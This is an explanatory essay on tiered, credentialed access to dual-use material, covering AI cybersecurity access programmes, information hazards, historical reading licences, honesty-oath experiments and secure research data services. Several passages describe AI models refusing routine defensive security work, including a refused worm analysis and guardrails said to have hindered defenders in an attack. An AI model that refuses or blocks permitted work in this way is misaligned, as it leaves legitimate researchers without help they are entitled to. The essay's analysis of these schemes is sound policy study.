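# Tiered, credentialed access to restricted technical materials and AI models for independent researchers

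## What is tiered, credentialed access?

Tiered, credentialed access is a way of sharing material that is useful to honest researchers but dangerous if misused. The material may be a text, a dataset, a scientific finding, a piece of software or an AI model. Its holder sets up several levels of access, each with its own entry conditions and rules of use, and admits people to a level only if they can show that they meet its conditions. This is an alternative to publishing everything, which would also equip attackers, and to releasing nothing, which would leave honest researchers without the material.

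A case from the spring of 2026 shows how hard it is to tell defenders from attackers by their requests. AppSec Santa (2026), a software security newsletter that its author calls a "single-author research practice", was studying a computer worm named Shai-Hulud. The worm's third variant had got into a release of the command-line tool of Bitwarden, a password manager, and from there it searched victims' machines for the login tokens of AI coding assistants, including Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic. AppSec Santa asked Claude Code to explain how the worm's install script collected the tokens and where it sent them. Claude Code refused and gave links to Anthropic's usage policy and an application form. Someone writing a detector for the worm would need that explanation, but so would someone writing the next worm, and both could ask for it in the same words.

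The writer applied at noon, naming the newsletter and citing published analyses of the worm, and got approval at 3:27 that afternoon. The writer then asked the same question (its wording is reported from memory) and got the full technical answer, because Anthropic now knew who was asking. The episode is good evidence that an honest applicant with public work can get access quickly, but it doesn't show how the same review would treat a dishonest applicant with a presentable website.

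### Dual use, information hazards and the vocabulary of access

A thing is dual use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, which may be a routine test or the first step of a break-in. The security firm Irregular notes in *Navigating Dual-Use* that a question about exploiting heap overflows, a class of memory error, might come from a defensive researcher or a hostile hacking group. Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that an AI system designed only for beneficial purposes is still dual use if somebody can modify it to serve harmful ones.

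The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied a more general term, "information hazard". Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of his typology, lists several kinds, and their differences matter when designing tiers. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and a holder can restrict access to the file that contains them. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without the detail. An idea that fits in one sentence is much harder to confine, since anyone given access can easily repeat it. An attention hazard arises when somebody merely points to ideas or data that are already known. Tiered access may itself add to this hazard, because a "restricted" label shows an attacker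 where to look.

Restricted material is anything its holder withholds from the public because someone could misuse it. An access tier is a level of access with its own entry conditions, permitted uses and safeguards. For instance, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* that OpenAI now runs two tiers in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, and gives partners in the higher tier a more powerful model. A credential is evidence that a person meets a tier's conditions, such as a verified identity, a training certificate or a record of published work. Vetting is the check of an applicant's identity, competence, purpose and trustworthiness before admission, and the gatekeeper is the person or body that uses the result to decide whether to admit them. A credential may cover only part of what vetting checks, as when a passport verifies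 an applicant's name but not their intentions.

Some holders use supervised access, in which admitted researchers work under conditions the holder controls, such as a secure room or a logged remote session. The holder often checks results before releasing them. Structured access is Shevlane's term for a related arrangement in AI, in which people use a model through a controlled interface and never receive a copy of it. An independent researcher has no university, company or government body to vouch for them, so a gatekeeper who relies on an employer's word has less evidence for judging them, however good their work is.

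### Five choices

Every scheme needs rules on what is restricted, who may apply, what the gatekeeper checks, the conditions of use, and what happens after a breach. The table gives these rules for a document, a dataset, and a hosted model, meaning a model that runs on its developer's or a cloud provider's servers. The document and dataset entries outline a typical arrangement. The hosted model entries follow Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the current version of the scheme that the newsletter writer joined.

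| Choice | Secret document | Confidential dataset | Hosted AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is restricted | The text | Records about identifiable people | Help with high-risk security work |
| Who may apply | People whose duties require them to read it | Researchers with a defined project | Individuals for the lowest of three tiers, organisations for all three |
| What the gatekeeper checks | Background and need to know | Training, project and employer | Identity, the applicant's security work, account security |
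| Conditions of use | Reading in a controlled room, no copies | Analysis in a secure room or remote session, with a check on results | Own internal work by default; Anthropic retains usage data, with some exemptions |
| After a breach | Loss of access, perhaps prosecution | Loss of access, perhaps penalties for the employer | Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access |

Restrictions often cover only some uses of a model. Anthropic, for example, sells its models to the public but limits some of what they will do. An earlier Anthropic help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, divided blocked activity into two categories. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware development and mass data theft, stayed blocked for everyone in the programme. Approved applicants could get access to high-risk dual uses, which include work with a legitimate defensive purpose, such as exploiting a vulnerability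 to test it. SecurityBrief UK, a trade news site, reported that Anthropic acknowledged many of the blocked actions are part of routine professional testing. The default restrictions therefore largely burden people with legitimate reasons to seek access, and the case for the scheme depends on how easily they can get it.

Only organisations may apply for the upper tiers of Anthropic's programme, so an individual who meets every standard of skill and conduct is still ineligible. Anthropic also considers the legal environment in which an organisation operates, the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access to them, and whom the work ultimately serves. An organisation that has done nothing wrong can therefore be refused because of its circumstances.

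Shevlane distinguishes conditions of use enforced by the software from those enforced by procedure. A developer who does not want a language model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from its training data, or could leave the model unchanged, vet users and reject anyone who plans to use it for diagnosis. Vetting keeps the capability available to people with other good uses for it, but the developer has to trust what applicants say about their plans.

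### What a holder can take back

The last row of the table leaves out a large difference. A reader who breaks the reading room's rules loses access to it but still knows what they read. If they made a copy, it can reach people no gatekeeper has screened. Shevlane notes that someone who shares information cannot later revoke it, and that information spreads easily. The first problem is serious because nobody predicts the effects of a technology well, and a disclosure that is harmless today may become harmful when a complementary tool appears.

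For some material, the holder can release the harmless part and withhold the rest. A government, for example, can state how many warheads it has without saying where they are. Shevlane argues that this approach fails for "how to" information, such as a weapon design or working code, because no partial release gives the recipient enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output and so published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of it. Shevlane allows that the people who took the trouble to do so may have been more responsible on average, but this is a very imprecise way to select responsible users.

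An AI model offers a way around the problem because people can use it remotely without being able to copy or inspect the underlying file. Shevlane compares this kind of access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The developer can require users to log in, monitor what they ask, ban those who break the rules, and remove a capability that turns out to be dangerous. These controls work only while users don't have the file. Once they have it, they can retrain the model until the original restrictions are gone, so the developer also needs controls against modification and reproduction. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, therefore raises the same problem as a secret document. A confidential dataset that never leaves its secure room is more like a model hosted by its developer.

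Providers do withdraw access. Anthropic cut off several users whose activity looked close to bioweapons research, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which cites the New York Times. Anthropic did not know whether they were trying to make a pathogen. It could act on suspicion because withdrawing access is easy and reversible, but this also means that an innocent biologist can lose access. In June 2026, the company shut off hosted models for all users after the US government imposed export controls on one of them, CyberScoop reported.

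Revoking access to a model limits only future use, and only after someone has noticed a reason to revoke it. The model's answers are themselves texts, and nobody can take them back from a user who has read them. Revocation also has no effect on someone who steals the model's parameters, because they can run the model outside the access system.

### Delay and assurance

Holders of technical materials and AI models restrict access to delay misuse and to assure people that the material or model is safe, or that its holder is handling a danger responsibly. Public debate tends to confuse these two purposes.

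Holders sometimes describe restriction as a way to delay wider access, which is a modest aim. Anthropic's launch statement for Opus 4.7, quoted by AppSec Santa, presents the model's new blocks as preparation for "a broad release of Mythos-class models", Mythos being its more capable line. It is unclear how long a delay restrictions can achieve. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, on security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, puts any technical lead of the American frontier companies at only a few months. It cites Kimi K3, a free and open Chinese model that rivals theirs, and Aisle, a Czech company that reproduced Mythos's bug-finding results with a smaller model and better surrounding software. If that estimate is right, it is strong evidence against any plan to confine such capabilities permanently, but weaker evidence against using restrictions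 to gain a head start. A few months may be long enough for defenders to repair the flaws a new model can find, provided they are given access. The delay is much less useful for flaws that have no available repair.

Assurance works differently because it needs outsiders who can check the claims. AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* includes objections from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the institute, a research body critical of the industry, to Anthropic's decision to withhold a model from the public as too dangerous. Khlaaf noted that Anthropic had published no comparison with existing security tools and no false-positive rates, and that withholding the model even from a limited independent evaluation kept experts from validating the company's claims. Another commentator in the same piece found the claims substantial. Outsiders cannot settle this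 disagreement while the company keeps the evidence to itself. The result is secrecy-based assurance, a claim of safety that outsiders must take on trust because the design or the evidence is secret. Secret designs have sometimes failed badly once outsiders examined them.

A scheme that admits only a dozen friendly partners may therefore delay misuse very well but assure only people already inclined to believe the holder. To provide wider assurance, a scheme must admit some people with a motive to find fault, give them enough access to find it, and leave them free to report it. This is compatible in principle with delaying misuse. Shevlane suggests that developers let academic researchers test the inner workings of a private model through indirect access, which would produce findings about safety without releasing the model.

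### Between publication and suppression

The case for full publication starts from a presumption in favour of knowledge and its dissemination, which Bostrom describes as commonly held. Open release lets anyone check a claim, build on a result or adapt a tool without asking permission. Restrictions can also hinder defenders. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a cyberattack in July 2026 that OpenAI researchers seem to have set off by accident while testing a system. According to the letter, other companies' closed models failed to help the defenders because of their guardrails, and an open model helped instead. The incident shows that refusals can do harm, though one case cannot establish that openness favours defence in general. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* notes that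 refusals can also block benign defensive work and still let through malicious requests from people who disguise their intent.

The strongest argument for full suppression is that publication can't be undone, whereas a holder who withholds too much can release the material later. Wider access also brings in more people who may do harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk* compared categories of risk across levels of access to AI models and concluded that the risk of malicious use rises as access widens. This finding is informed judgement, based on closed-door meetings with developers and researchers, a survey and expert interviews, rather than a count of actual misuse. But suppression binds only the holder, so if a rival publishes something equivalent, honest researchers will have gone without access for nothing.

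Tiered access is meant to keep most of the benefit of publication with less loss of safety. This works only if people differ in the risk they pose and a gatekeeper can tell them apart without too much expense or effort. A filter that checks only the request, like the one that stopped the newsletter writer, can't tell them apart because well-meaning and malicious people can send the same request. The gatekeeper therefore has to learn something about the person. If the gatekeeper misjudges someone, the provider of a hosted model can partly correct the error by monitoring use and withdrawing access. The holder of a text can't correct it once the person has read the text, and so relies almost entirely on the reader's word.

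## What do oaths and reading licences achieve?

Long before AI models, people who held dangerous or sacred knowledge relied on readers' promises, usually backed by some other check. The table compares four such systems. The Hippocratic Oath is an ancient Greek oath for physicians. The Index was the list of books that the Catholic Church forbade its members to read. Tantric texts belong to Vajrayāna, a branch of Buddhism whose teachers regard its practices as powerful and easily misused. The Bodleian is the University of Oxford's main library.

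| Regime | What the gatekeeper checked | Promise or condition | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocratic Oath | Kinship, or a covenant with a teacher | Teach medicine only to kin and sworn pupils | Loss of good name |
| Licence to read books on the Index | Profession, need, standing | Keep the books from others, often delete passages | Church penalties, including the Inquisition |
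| Tantric initiation | Preparation, as judged by a teacher | A pledge that includes secrecy | A broken vow and its spiritual effects |
| Bodleian reader's card | Identity, address, research need | Do not damage or remove the books | Prosecution for theft or damage |

A physician who swore the Hippocratic Oath promised to teach medicine only to his own sons, his teacher's sons and pupils who had signed a covenant and taken the oath. Physicians therefore controlled who could join the next generation of the profession. The closing lines wish a good reputation on those who keep the oath and a bad one on those who break it, which matters only to people who care about their reputation. Restricting who can be taught also limits how many people can practise, and the wording doesn't show whether the rule was meant to do that, to protect patients, or both.

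### Licences to read forbidden books

The Index of 1559 banned nearly six hundred authors. Forty-seven of them were physicians, nearly all listed for their religion rather than their medicine (Marcus 2020, *Escaping the Index of Prohibited Books*). Professors at Bologna sent Rome long lists of medical books and asked for exemptions. The pope's theologian refused a general licence for the university and told doctors to apply individually for the books "most necessary for their profession". The naturalist Ulisse Aldrovandi applied through his Jesuit confessor and named his brother, who represented a religious order in Rome, as his warrantor. Some modern schemes similarly ask unaffiliated applicants for a sponsor. The outcome of Aldrovandi's request is unknown, but he had a licence by 1566.

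Approval depended mainly on whether an applicant's work required the book. In *Forbidden Knowledge*, Marcus (2020) studied nearly six thousand requests for licences to "keep and read" banned books. Licences granted to physicians make up about a tenth of them. She concludes that reading prohibited books was a widespread part of Catholic professional life.

Officials sometimes turned to licensing because they doubted that a ban would work. In 1621 the cardinals who interpreted the decrees of the Council of Trent, a sixteenth-century church council, banned printed commentaries on those decrees. The separate body that ran the Index thought the ban would be hard to enforce because it covered many authors and important legal works. McMahon and Marcus (2025) report in *Beyond Sarpi* that this body decided to license everyone who applied to the pope's theologian. They found at least 521 requests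 for books about the council in roughly twenty years. Officials almost always approved bishops who applied, and only a few licences in the whole collection specifically excluded a legal commentary on the council.

Gatekeepers who approve nearly everyone may have a sound pool of applicants, or they may be judging applicants by their rank. The pope's physician wrote, before the Index was published, that he was certain of getting a licence. Yet officials did distinguish between books. Agostinho Barbosa, a legal scholar whose commentary was on the Index, had to ask permission to read his own work. His request also listed Paolo Sarpi's hostile history of the Council of Trent, and officials refused him that one.

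Reading licences came with conditions. Federico Borromeo, the archbishop of Milan, could keep banned books in his library so long as they did "not come into the hands of others". Davies (2021), in *Review of Forbidden knowledge*, notes that deleting passages on an official list became a standard condition. Some owners cut the text out with a blade, while others only drew a thin line through it or inserted blank paper. The commentaries on the council needed no deletions, so the Church relied entirely on controlling who read them.

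The licences made honest readers more cautious. Handwritten collections of the cardinals' rulings had circulated for decades without formal requests to read them, but McMahon and Marcus found that after the ban on the printed versions, readers began asking permission for the manuscripts too. The licences had less effect on people who never applied, such as the physicians Marcus describes, who smuggled books instead.

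### Initiation and the warning notice

Tantric Buddhism restricts texts partly to protect their readers. The *Restricted Texts Policy* of Lotsawa House, an online library of Tibetan translations, gives two reasons for secrecy: unprepared students may misapply the practices and harm themselves, and casual sharing may weaken the tradition. A student needs an empowerment (an initiation ceremony), a reading transmission and oral instruction from a qualified master, often after extensive preparatory practice. The student also takes samaya, a pledge that practitioners maintain through daily confession.

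Whoever passes on the teaching is responsible for keeping it secret. Dakini Translations' *The Unbreakable Diamond 'Vajra Marriage' Commitment Ring* (2022) quotes an Indian master's list of vows, in which disclosing secret teachings to the uninitiated is the seventh "root downfall", a grave breach. A teacher who admits someone unready therefore breaks a vow, whereas a modern review team that approves the wrong applicant may face no consequences.

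Publishers have struggled to reproduce this check at a distance. Some sell restricted translations only to buyers who say when, where and from whom they received the empowerment. Lotsawa House thinks that system is open to abuse and that it couldn't run it, since it can't track every ceremony or judge which teachers are legitimate. 84000 is a project that translates the Tibetan Buddhist canon. Its policy, *Restricted Texts*, describes restricted access as "either a mere formality" or very difficult to implement. After consulting senior teachers, the project chose to publish its translations openly.

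84000 instead publishes its tantras with a notice that the tradition sets restrictions and commitments. It advises practitioners who are unsure to consult the authorities of their lineage, and leaves readers responsible for whether they read or share the texts. 84000 doesn't check readers or ask them to promise anything. The notice can guide someone who already accepts the tradition's authority, but other readers can ignore it. Both organisations point out that almost all the restricted material is already available to anyone who looks, so strictly limiting access on one website would protect little. Lotsawa House also describes an inflationary process, in which each teacher or publisher who releases a text sets a precedent for the others. When many people hold copies, the least strict holder in effect determines how accessible the text is.

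### A promise that protects the books

The Bodleian's declaration has a different purpose. *The life and death of a library*, an article in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, gives the text: readers promise not to remove, mark or damage any object in the library's custody, not to bring fire into the library or smoke there, and to obey the rules. None of this limits what readers may do with knowledge from the books, so a chemist could memorise a recipe for poison in the reading room without breaking the promise.

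Practice also varies. According to the Bodleian Libraries shop, every reader must read the oath aloud when seeking admission, but the writer in Cherwell admits to never having sworn it. The admission check is light and doesn't depend on an employer. Bodleian Libraries' *Independent researchers applying for a Bodleian Reader card* asks for proof of identity and address, a written statement of research need and a visit in person. This is enough when the main risk is damage to a book, because staff can watch the reading room and inspect the book afterwards.

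### How an oath could change behaviour

An oath may work through conscience, because people who freely give their word may feel bound to keep it. *Coordination with Communication under Oath* bases its experiment on this idea from the social psychology of commitment. Its participants signed voluntarily before they entered the laboratory. Ticking a mandatory box on an application is a much weaker version of the same act.

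An oath also creates a record that the reader knew the rule. This helps when a breach comes from confusion, and it removes ignorance as an excuse for a deliberate one. A signed form works as well as a ceremony if it states the rule clearly.

Finally, an oath can provide a basis for punishment. The Aix-Marseille School of Economics (AMSE) observes in a research summary that societies have used both penalties for lying and institutions that commit people to the truth beforehand. It gives the example of a merchant in antiquity who had to swear to his claim that robbers had attacked him on a journey. Where the law makes a false oath or a breach of sworn secrecy a crime, the threat of punishment extends to people whose conscience would not stop them. The US Census Bureau's sworn status for outside researchers works this way. An honour system relies only on conscience and reputation. Even a legal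 oath deters very little if nobody is likely to discover the breach.

### Experiments on honesty oaths

Laboratory experiments mainly test an oath's effect on conscience, because participants face no prosecution for lying. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019), in *Truth-telling under Oath*, invited people to sign a solemn oath and then gave them chances to lie for money. One version of the task was worded neutrally, while a "loaded" version reminded participants that a lie is a lie. They report that the oath cut falsehoods by half in the loaded version and had a weaker effect in the neutral one. Participants under oath also took significantly longer to decide whether to lie. An oath seems to work best when people can see that it applies to the choice they are making.

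Other experiments found smaller or less certain effects. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* used a game in which one player sends another a message that may be false. The share of dishonest messages was 56 per cent without an oath and 41 per cent with one, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance even on a one-sided test (p = 0.070). The effect was clearer for selfish lies told at the other player's expense, which the oath more than halved. It had much less effect on lies that benefited both players. An oath may therefore do less to stop a researcher from passing a restricted file to a trusted colleague, since the researcher may well think that everyone gains.

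Jacquemet, James and colleagues (2021), in *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, moved the test online, where workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk flipped coins and reported the number of heads. An oath reduced the share who told "big" lies by roughly 27 per cent. It did not reduce shirking, the failure to do the task properly, which is not very surprising since the oath covered truthfulness and not diligence. But many leaks come from carelessness, and a promise to be honest may not reduce them.

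*Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found an average effect of d = −0.13, or about an eighth of a standard deviation, across a series of studies in several countries. This is considerably smaller than earlier meta-analyses had reported. It is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 0.79, so if half of a group would cheat without an oath, about 44 per cent would cheat with one. In one of the studies the oath increased dishonesty, which the paper discusses as reactance, the urge to resist pressure. It also notes that previous work had often found no effect, especially outside the laboratory.

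*Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, a famous paper published in the journal PNAS in 2012, reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. The journal retracted the paper in 2021 over evidence of fabricated data, so it doesn't support moving the signature to the top of a scheme's application form.

### The determined wrongdoer

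These experiments concern people facing a small temptation they did not seek out. Someone who applies for restricted material in order to misuse it has already made that decision, and a false oath is just one more step in the plan. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2020), in *Who'll stop lying under oath?*, come closest to testing this difference. Their participants earned income and declared it for tax, so the experimenters could separate people who lied partially from chronic liars. The oath reduced the number of partial liars but not the number of chronic liars. Those who responded to it tended to become fully honest.

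If chronic liars in a tax game resemble people with serious harmful plans, an oath deters the offenders a holder worries about least. The resemblance is a guess, because no participant was plotting a crime, but it is more likely to overstate the value of oaths than to understate it, because a determined attacker has more to gain than a participant cheating for pocket money and has had more time to prepare. How much this matters depends on the material. A data archive gains a good deal by halving its casual breaches, but a holder of material that lets one person cause a catastrophe can take little reassurance from the average honesty of the other readers.

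Respectable readers can abuse their access, as one library case shows. Farhad Hakimzadeh, a wealthy scholar and publisher, used a scalpel to cut pages from rare books at the British Library and the Bodleian and put them into his own copies. *Academic jailed for two years for vandalising antique books* (Judd, 2009) reports that staff suspected nothing for years, until a professor noticed leaves missing from a seventeenth-century travel book. Investigators then examined 842 books he had consulted and found 143 defaced, though The White Review's *ninety nine one hundred* gives the figure as 112. He admitted fourteen charges of theft and was sentenced to two years in prison. Appeal judges later cut the sentence to twelve months, according to LCCSA's *Book page thief sentence halved* (2009).

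The judge didn't need an oath to establish what Hakimzadeh knew, and told him, "As an author, you cannot have been unaware of the damage". The useful evidence was the list of books he had requested, which investigators used to work out where to look. The court punished him under ordinary theft law. Investigators could also check the books for missing pages, but a holder of secrets has no such gap to find when a reader memorises a page.

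### What a teacher adds

With both oaths and licences, the gatekeeper knows the applicant only from a few documents. Long study under a teacher addresses this weakness. A teacher who works beside a student for years sees whether the student admits mistakes, keeps small confidences and follows tedious rules when nobody seems to be watching. An impostor can behave well for an interview, but keeping it up for years is hard. The teacher can also release material gradually and stop at the first bad sign, so a misjudgement need not expose everything.

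The teacher also has a reputation to lose if a student misuses the knowledge, and in the tantric case the teacher answers for a vow as well. A warrantor like Aldrovandi's brother risks his reputation in a similar way, though he may have seen far less of the applicant's work. The case for apprenticeship as vetting rests on this reasoning and on long custom, without measurements comparable to those for oaths. Any benefit probably owes little to personal loyalty itself. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* also tested commitment to another individual and found no effect on dishonesty, though a commitment made during an experiment is a poor substitute for years of shared work.

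Observation helps only if the observer sees the relevant behaviour. Library staff saw Hakimzadeh regularly for years, but he seemed a courteous scholar and kept the scalpel out of view of the cameras. A teacher may also be a poor judge, or may want fees and followers. Study Buddhism's *Common Root Tantric Vows* explains that a student in the tantric tradition may keep a respectful distance from a master who proves unqualified or behaves improperly.

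The method is also slow, and it favours people who can find a teacher. Lotsawa House notes that masters now often give empowerments to large audiences around the world. A student in such a crowd can truthfully name the date, the place and the master, even if the master has never spoken to them individually.

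## How do data services vet and supervise researchers?

A data service that admits thousands of researchers can't get to know each of them personally, so it controls more than admission. It also reviews the project, limits the detail in the data, decides where the work happens and inspects the results. The danger is usually disclosure, in which someone learns a private fact about an identifiable person. A leaked diagnosis can hurt a patient even if the researcher meant no harm, so these services have to plan for carelessness as well as malice.

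### The Five Safes

Many services organise their controls around the Five Safes, a framework from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS). The framework divides the decision to grant access into five questions about the project, the people, the data, the setting and the outputs. The Bennett Institute's *The 'Five Safes' Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023) traces it to a description of the ONS's secure data laboratory.

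Suppose a health researcher wants to know whether nurses who work nights have more heart attacks. The service first asks whether this use of the data is lawful, ethical and sensible (safe projects), and might refuse if published tables already answered the question. It then asks whether she can be trusted with the records (safe people), and usually requires training. Before she sees the records, staff consider what they could reveal, remove names, and may replace exact dates of birth with years (safe data). She does the analysis in a secure room or a remote session that limits mistakes and unauthorised use (safe settings). When she wants to take a table away, someone checks that it doesn't reveal facts about individuals (safe outputs).

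That last check is harder than it sounds. Suppose her table counts heart attacks in three districts as 23, 31 and 2, with a total of 56. A neighbour might recognise the two people in the third district. Blanking that cell doesn't help, because anyone can recover the number by subtracting 23 and 31 from 56. UK Biobank (2026), a large British health database, advises its researchers to leave suppressed counts out of the total, which would then be 54. Researchers can also round each count to the nearest multiple of five or a larger number, then add up the rounded values (25 + 30 + 0 = 55).

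A service can relax one control if the others are strong enough. The Five Safes website groups projects, people and settings as managerial controls, and data and outputs as statistical controls, and advises services to judge all five together. A file meant for open sharing has to be safe in itself because its publisher can't control who uses it or where, while a secure room allows much more detailed records. The danger is that a service can address all five headings even when some of its answers are weak.

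The five questions may not carry equal weight either. Ritchie and Tava argue in *'Five Safes' or 'One Plus Four Safes'?* that the project comes first, because it settles whether the expected benefit to society outweighs the potential loss of privacy. The questions about people, settings and outputs then concern how to carry out that decision, and the other four questions together determine how detailed the data should be. They concede that many of the costs and benefits cannot be measured. A review panel is therefore making a value judgement, even if its form looks technical.

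### Inside a US research data centre

The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers are among the strictest examples of this model. They are secure sites across the continental United States where researchers can study confidential records, including the Census Bureau's data on households and businesses.

Applicants begin with a written proposal. The U.S. Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026) direct them to the Standard Application Process, a shared federal portal that forwards requests for another agency's data to that agency. Congress called for a common process in 2018. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* lists "other individuals, as appropriate" among those who may apply, which could include researchers without an employer but doesn't guarantee them access.

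The agency that owns the data decides whether to approve the project. Virginia Tech's *Restricted Microdata Program*, a guide for researchers who use the centre at Georgetown University, lists what a proposal needs: a reason why public data won't do, a plan for keeping the data confidential, feasibility and scientific merit. It also notes an emphasis on statistical models over tables. A model's estimates usually summarise many people, whereas a cell in a detailed table can contain only two. FSRDC's *The Researcher Handbook* (2024) says that, where this requirement applies, a project must by law benefit the Census Bureau's data programmes, so the bureau may reject a sound study that is of no use to it.

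The researcher then has to get Special Sworn Status, which requires a background investigation and fingerprinting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data*. The oath therefore follows these checks, and it is legally enforceable. University of Illinois Chicago's *Chicago Research Data Center* lists penalties ranging from termination of the project to a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

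Sworn researchers seem to take on an employee's duty of secrecy without an employee's legal protection. Virginia Tech describes them as unpaid Census Bureau employees. But the Atlanta Research Data Center's *ARDC Fact Sheet* cautions that researchers from outside the federal government are not employees or agents of the United States, and so are responsible for their own negligent or wrongful acts.

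The U.S. Census Bureau stated in 2024 that files typically take about six weeks to become available after a project is approved, with occasional delays, and that the centres charge fees. The background investigation and the project review take further time. Such slow access is tolerable for a study lasting several years but would be useless to someone who needs an answer the same afternoon, like the newsletter writer studying the worm.

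Much of the supervision comes from the design and rules of the room where researchers work. Georgetown University (2019) described a room with twelve terminals connected to remote servers, a badge reader at the door, a security system with a 24-hour camera, and a ban on electronic devices. Nothing can be taken out without approval, and results must pass a formal disclosure review. The U.S. Census Bureau's pages differ on whether all researchers must travel to such a room. *Apply for Access to Restricted-Use Census Bureau Microdata* places all researcher access in the centres, while the Bureau's page on the application process mentions virtual access in some cases.

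Secure rooms suit large datasets because much of the harm would come from copying in bulk, and a researcher could remember a figure but not half a million records. They offer less protection for a short recipe or a single dangerous idea. Disclosure review has a similar limit because reviewers look for facts about identifiable people, so a holder of dual-use material would have to train them to look for something else.

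### Accredited researchers in the UK

The UK has written much of the same approach into law. *What is the Five Safes framework?*, an explainer for researchers, credits the framework with helping to shape the research provisions of the Digital Economy Act 2017. Under those provisions, both researchers and their projects need accreditation, so an accredited researcher still needs approval for each new project.

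The UK Data Service, which holds social and economic data, runs a SecureLab for what it calls Approved Researchers. Its *What is the Five Safes framework?* describes the same sequence as in the American centres, in which data owners approve projects for the public good, researchers receive training and authorisation, and staff screen outputs. Other secure research environments across the UK, including those of Health Data Research UK, adopted the framework in 2020.

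### A lighter scheme built on contracts

UK Biobank ran a much lighter scheme for most of its history. It recruited 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010, collected their samples and health information, and opened the data to researchers worldwide in 2012. An institution had to show a track record of legitimate health research and be based in a country not under UK, US or EU sanctions. Individual researchers had to belong to a recognised research organisation, which excludes most independent researchers, however well qualified. Staff ran background checks on applicants.

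The institution then signed a non-negotiable Material Transfer Agreement, promising to hold the data securely, share them with nobody else and erase its copies when the three-year project ended. Researchers then downloaded the files and worked on their own computers. Institutions declared their compliance each year, and staff checked publications against the approved project and the list of registered researchers.

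UK Biobank described this arrangement in the terms of the Five Safes, and the table sets its version beside that of the American centres.

| Control | US research data centre | UK Biobank before April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Agency reviews the proposal | Staff and a committee review the proposal |
| Safe people | Background investigation, fingerprints, sworn status | Background checks, employer, sanctions screening |
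| Safe data | Detailed confidential records, so the other controls matter more | Names and other direct identifiers removed |
| Safe settings | Monitored room, no devices | A contract requiring security; by default from 2024, a cloud platform |
| Safe outputs | Review before results leave | Review of publications, but no check on files leaving the platform |

The entries for settings and outputs differ most. A contract can require researchers to keep data secure, but it doesn't stop them from breaking the rules. Reviewing a publication can reveal that a study departed from its purpose, but only after the researcher has had the data for months or years.

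UK Biobank chose this design partly because, as its committee notes, the technology behind today's secure environments didn't exist in 2012 and downloading was then the normal way to share research data. The scheme also reached far more people than a few secure rooms could, with tens of thousands of researchers on several thousand projects receiving downloads over twelve years. But UK Biobank could not keep track of the copies. By 2026, around 700 institutions with expired agreements had not confirmed that they had deleted the data.

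### Data posted by mistake

Many of the known exposures came from researchers trying to share their work openly. Scientific journals commonly require authors to publish their analysis code, and some researchers uploaded participants' data along with it to GitHub, a code-sharing website. GeekWeek's *Alarm wokół UK Biobank. Badacze mogli przypadkowo publikować wrażliwe dane zdrowotne*, a Polish report on an investigation by the Guardian, describes one such dataset, which contained the sex, birth month and year, and dated hospital diagnoses of more than 400,000 people.

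The files contained no names, but with one volunteer's consent, the journalists found that person's record using only the month and year of birth and details of a major operation. An acquaintance or a former spouse might easily know both, and could then read the rest of the person's diagnoses.

Between July and December 2025, UK Biobank sent GitHub about 80 legal notices, which led it to remove hundreds of repositories, but some of the material stayed available for a long time in other archives and copies. Vetting would have done little to prevent the uploads, since the people responsible were genuine researchers working on genuine projects. They were able to upload the data by accident because it was on their own machines, so the committee's remedy is to keep researchers from holding the files.

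UK Biobank replied that it knew of no case in which anyone had identified a participant without the participant's active cooperation. Its committee later described this as a rate of fewer than one in 500,000 over fourteen years. That figure counts only cases UK Biobank learned of, and someone who looked up a neighbour would have no reason to report it. The committee also found "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" in work on re-identification and recommended commissioning new research.

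### Data listed for sale

In 2021 UK Biobank opened a cloud platform to all researchers, letting them analyse the data without downloading them, and in 2024 it made the platform the default. In March 2026 the campaign group medConfidential complained that the platform was "seemingly without output checking". The group's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) added that nobody independent had assessed whether the platform met the Five Safes.

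On 14 April an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that were already public. Three seemed to offer records of individual participants, and one of those advertised records of all 500,000 participants.

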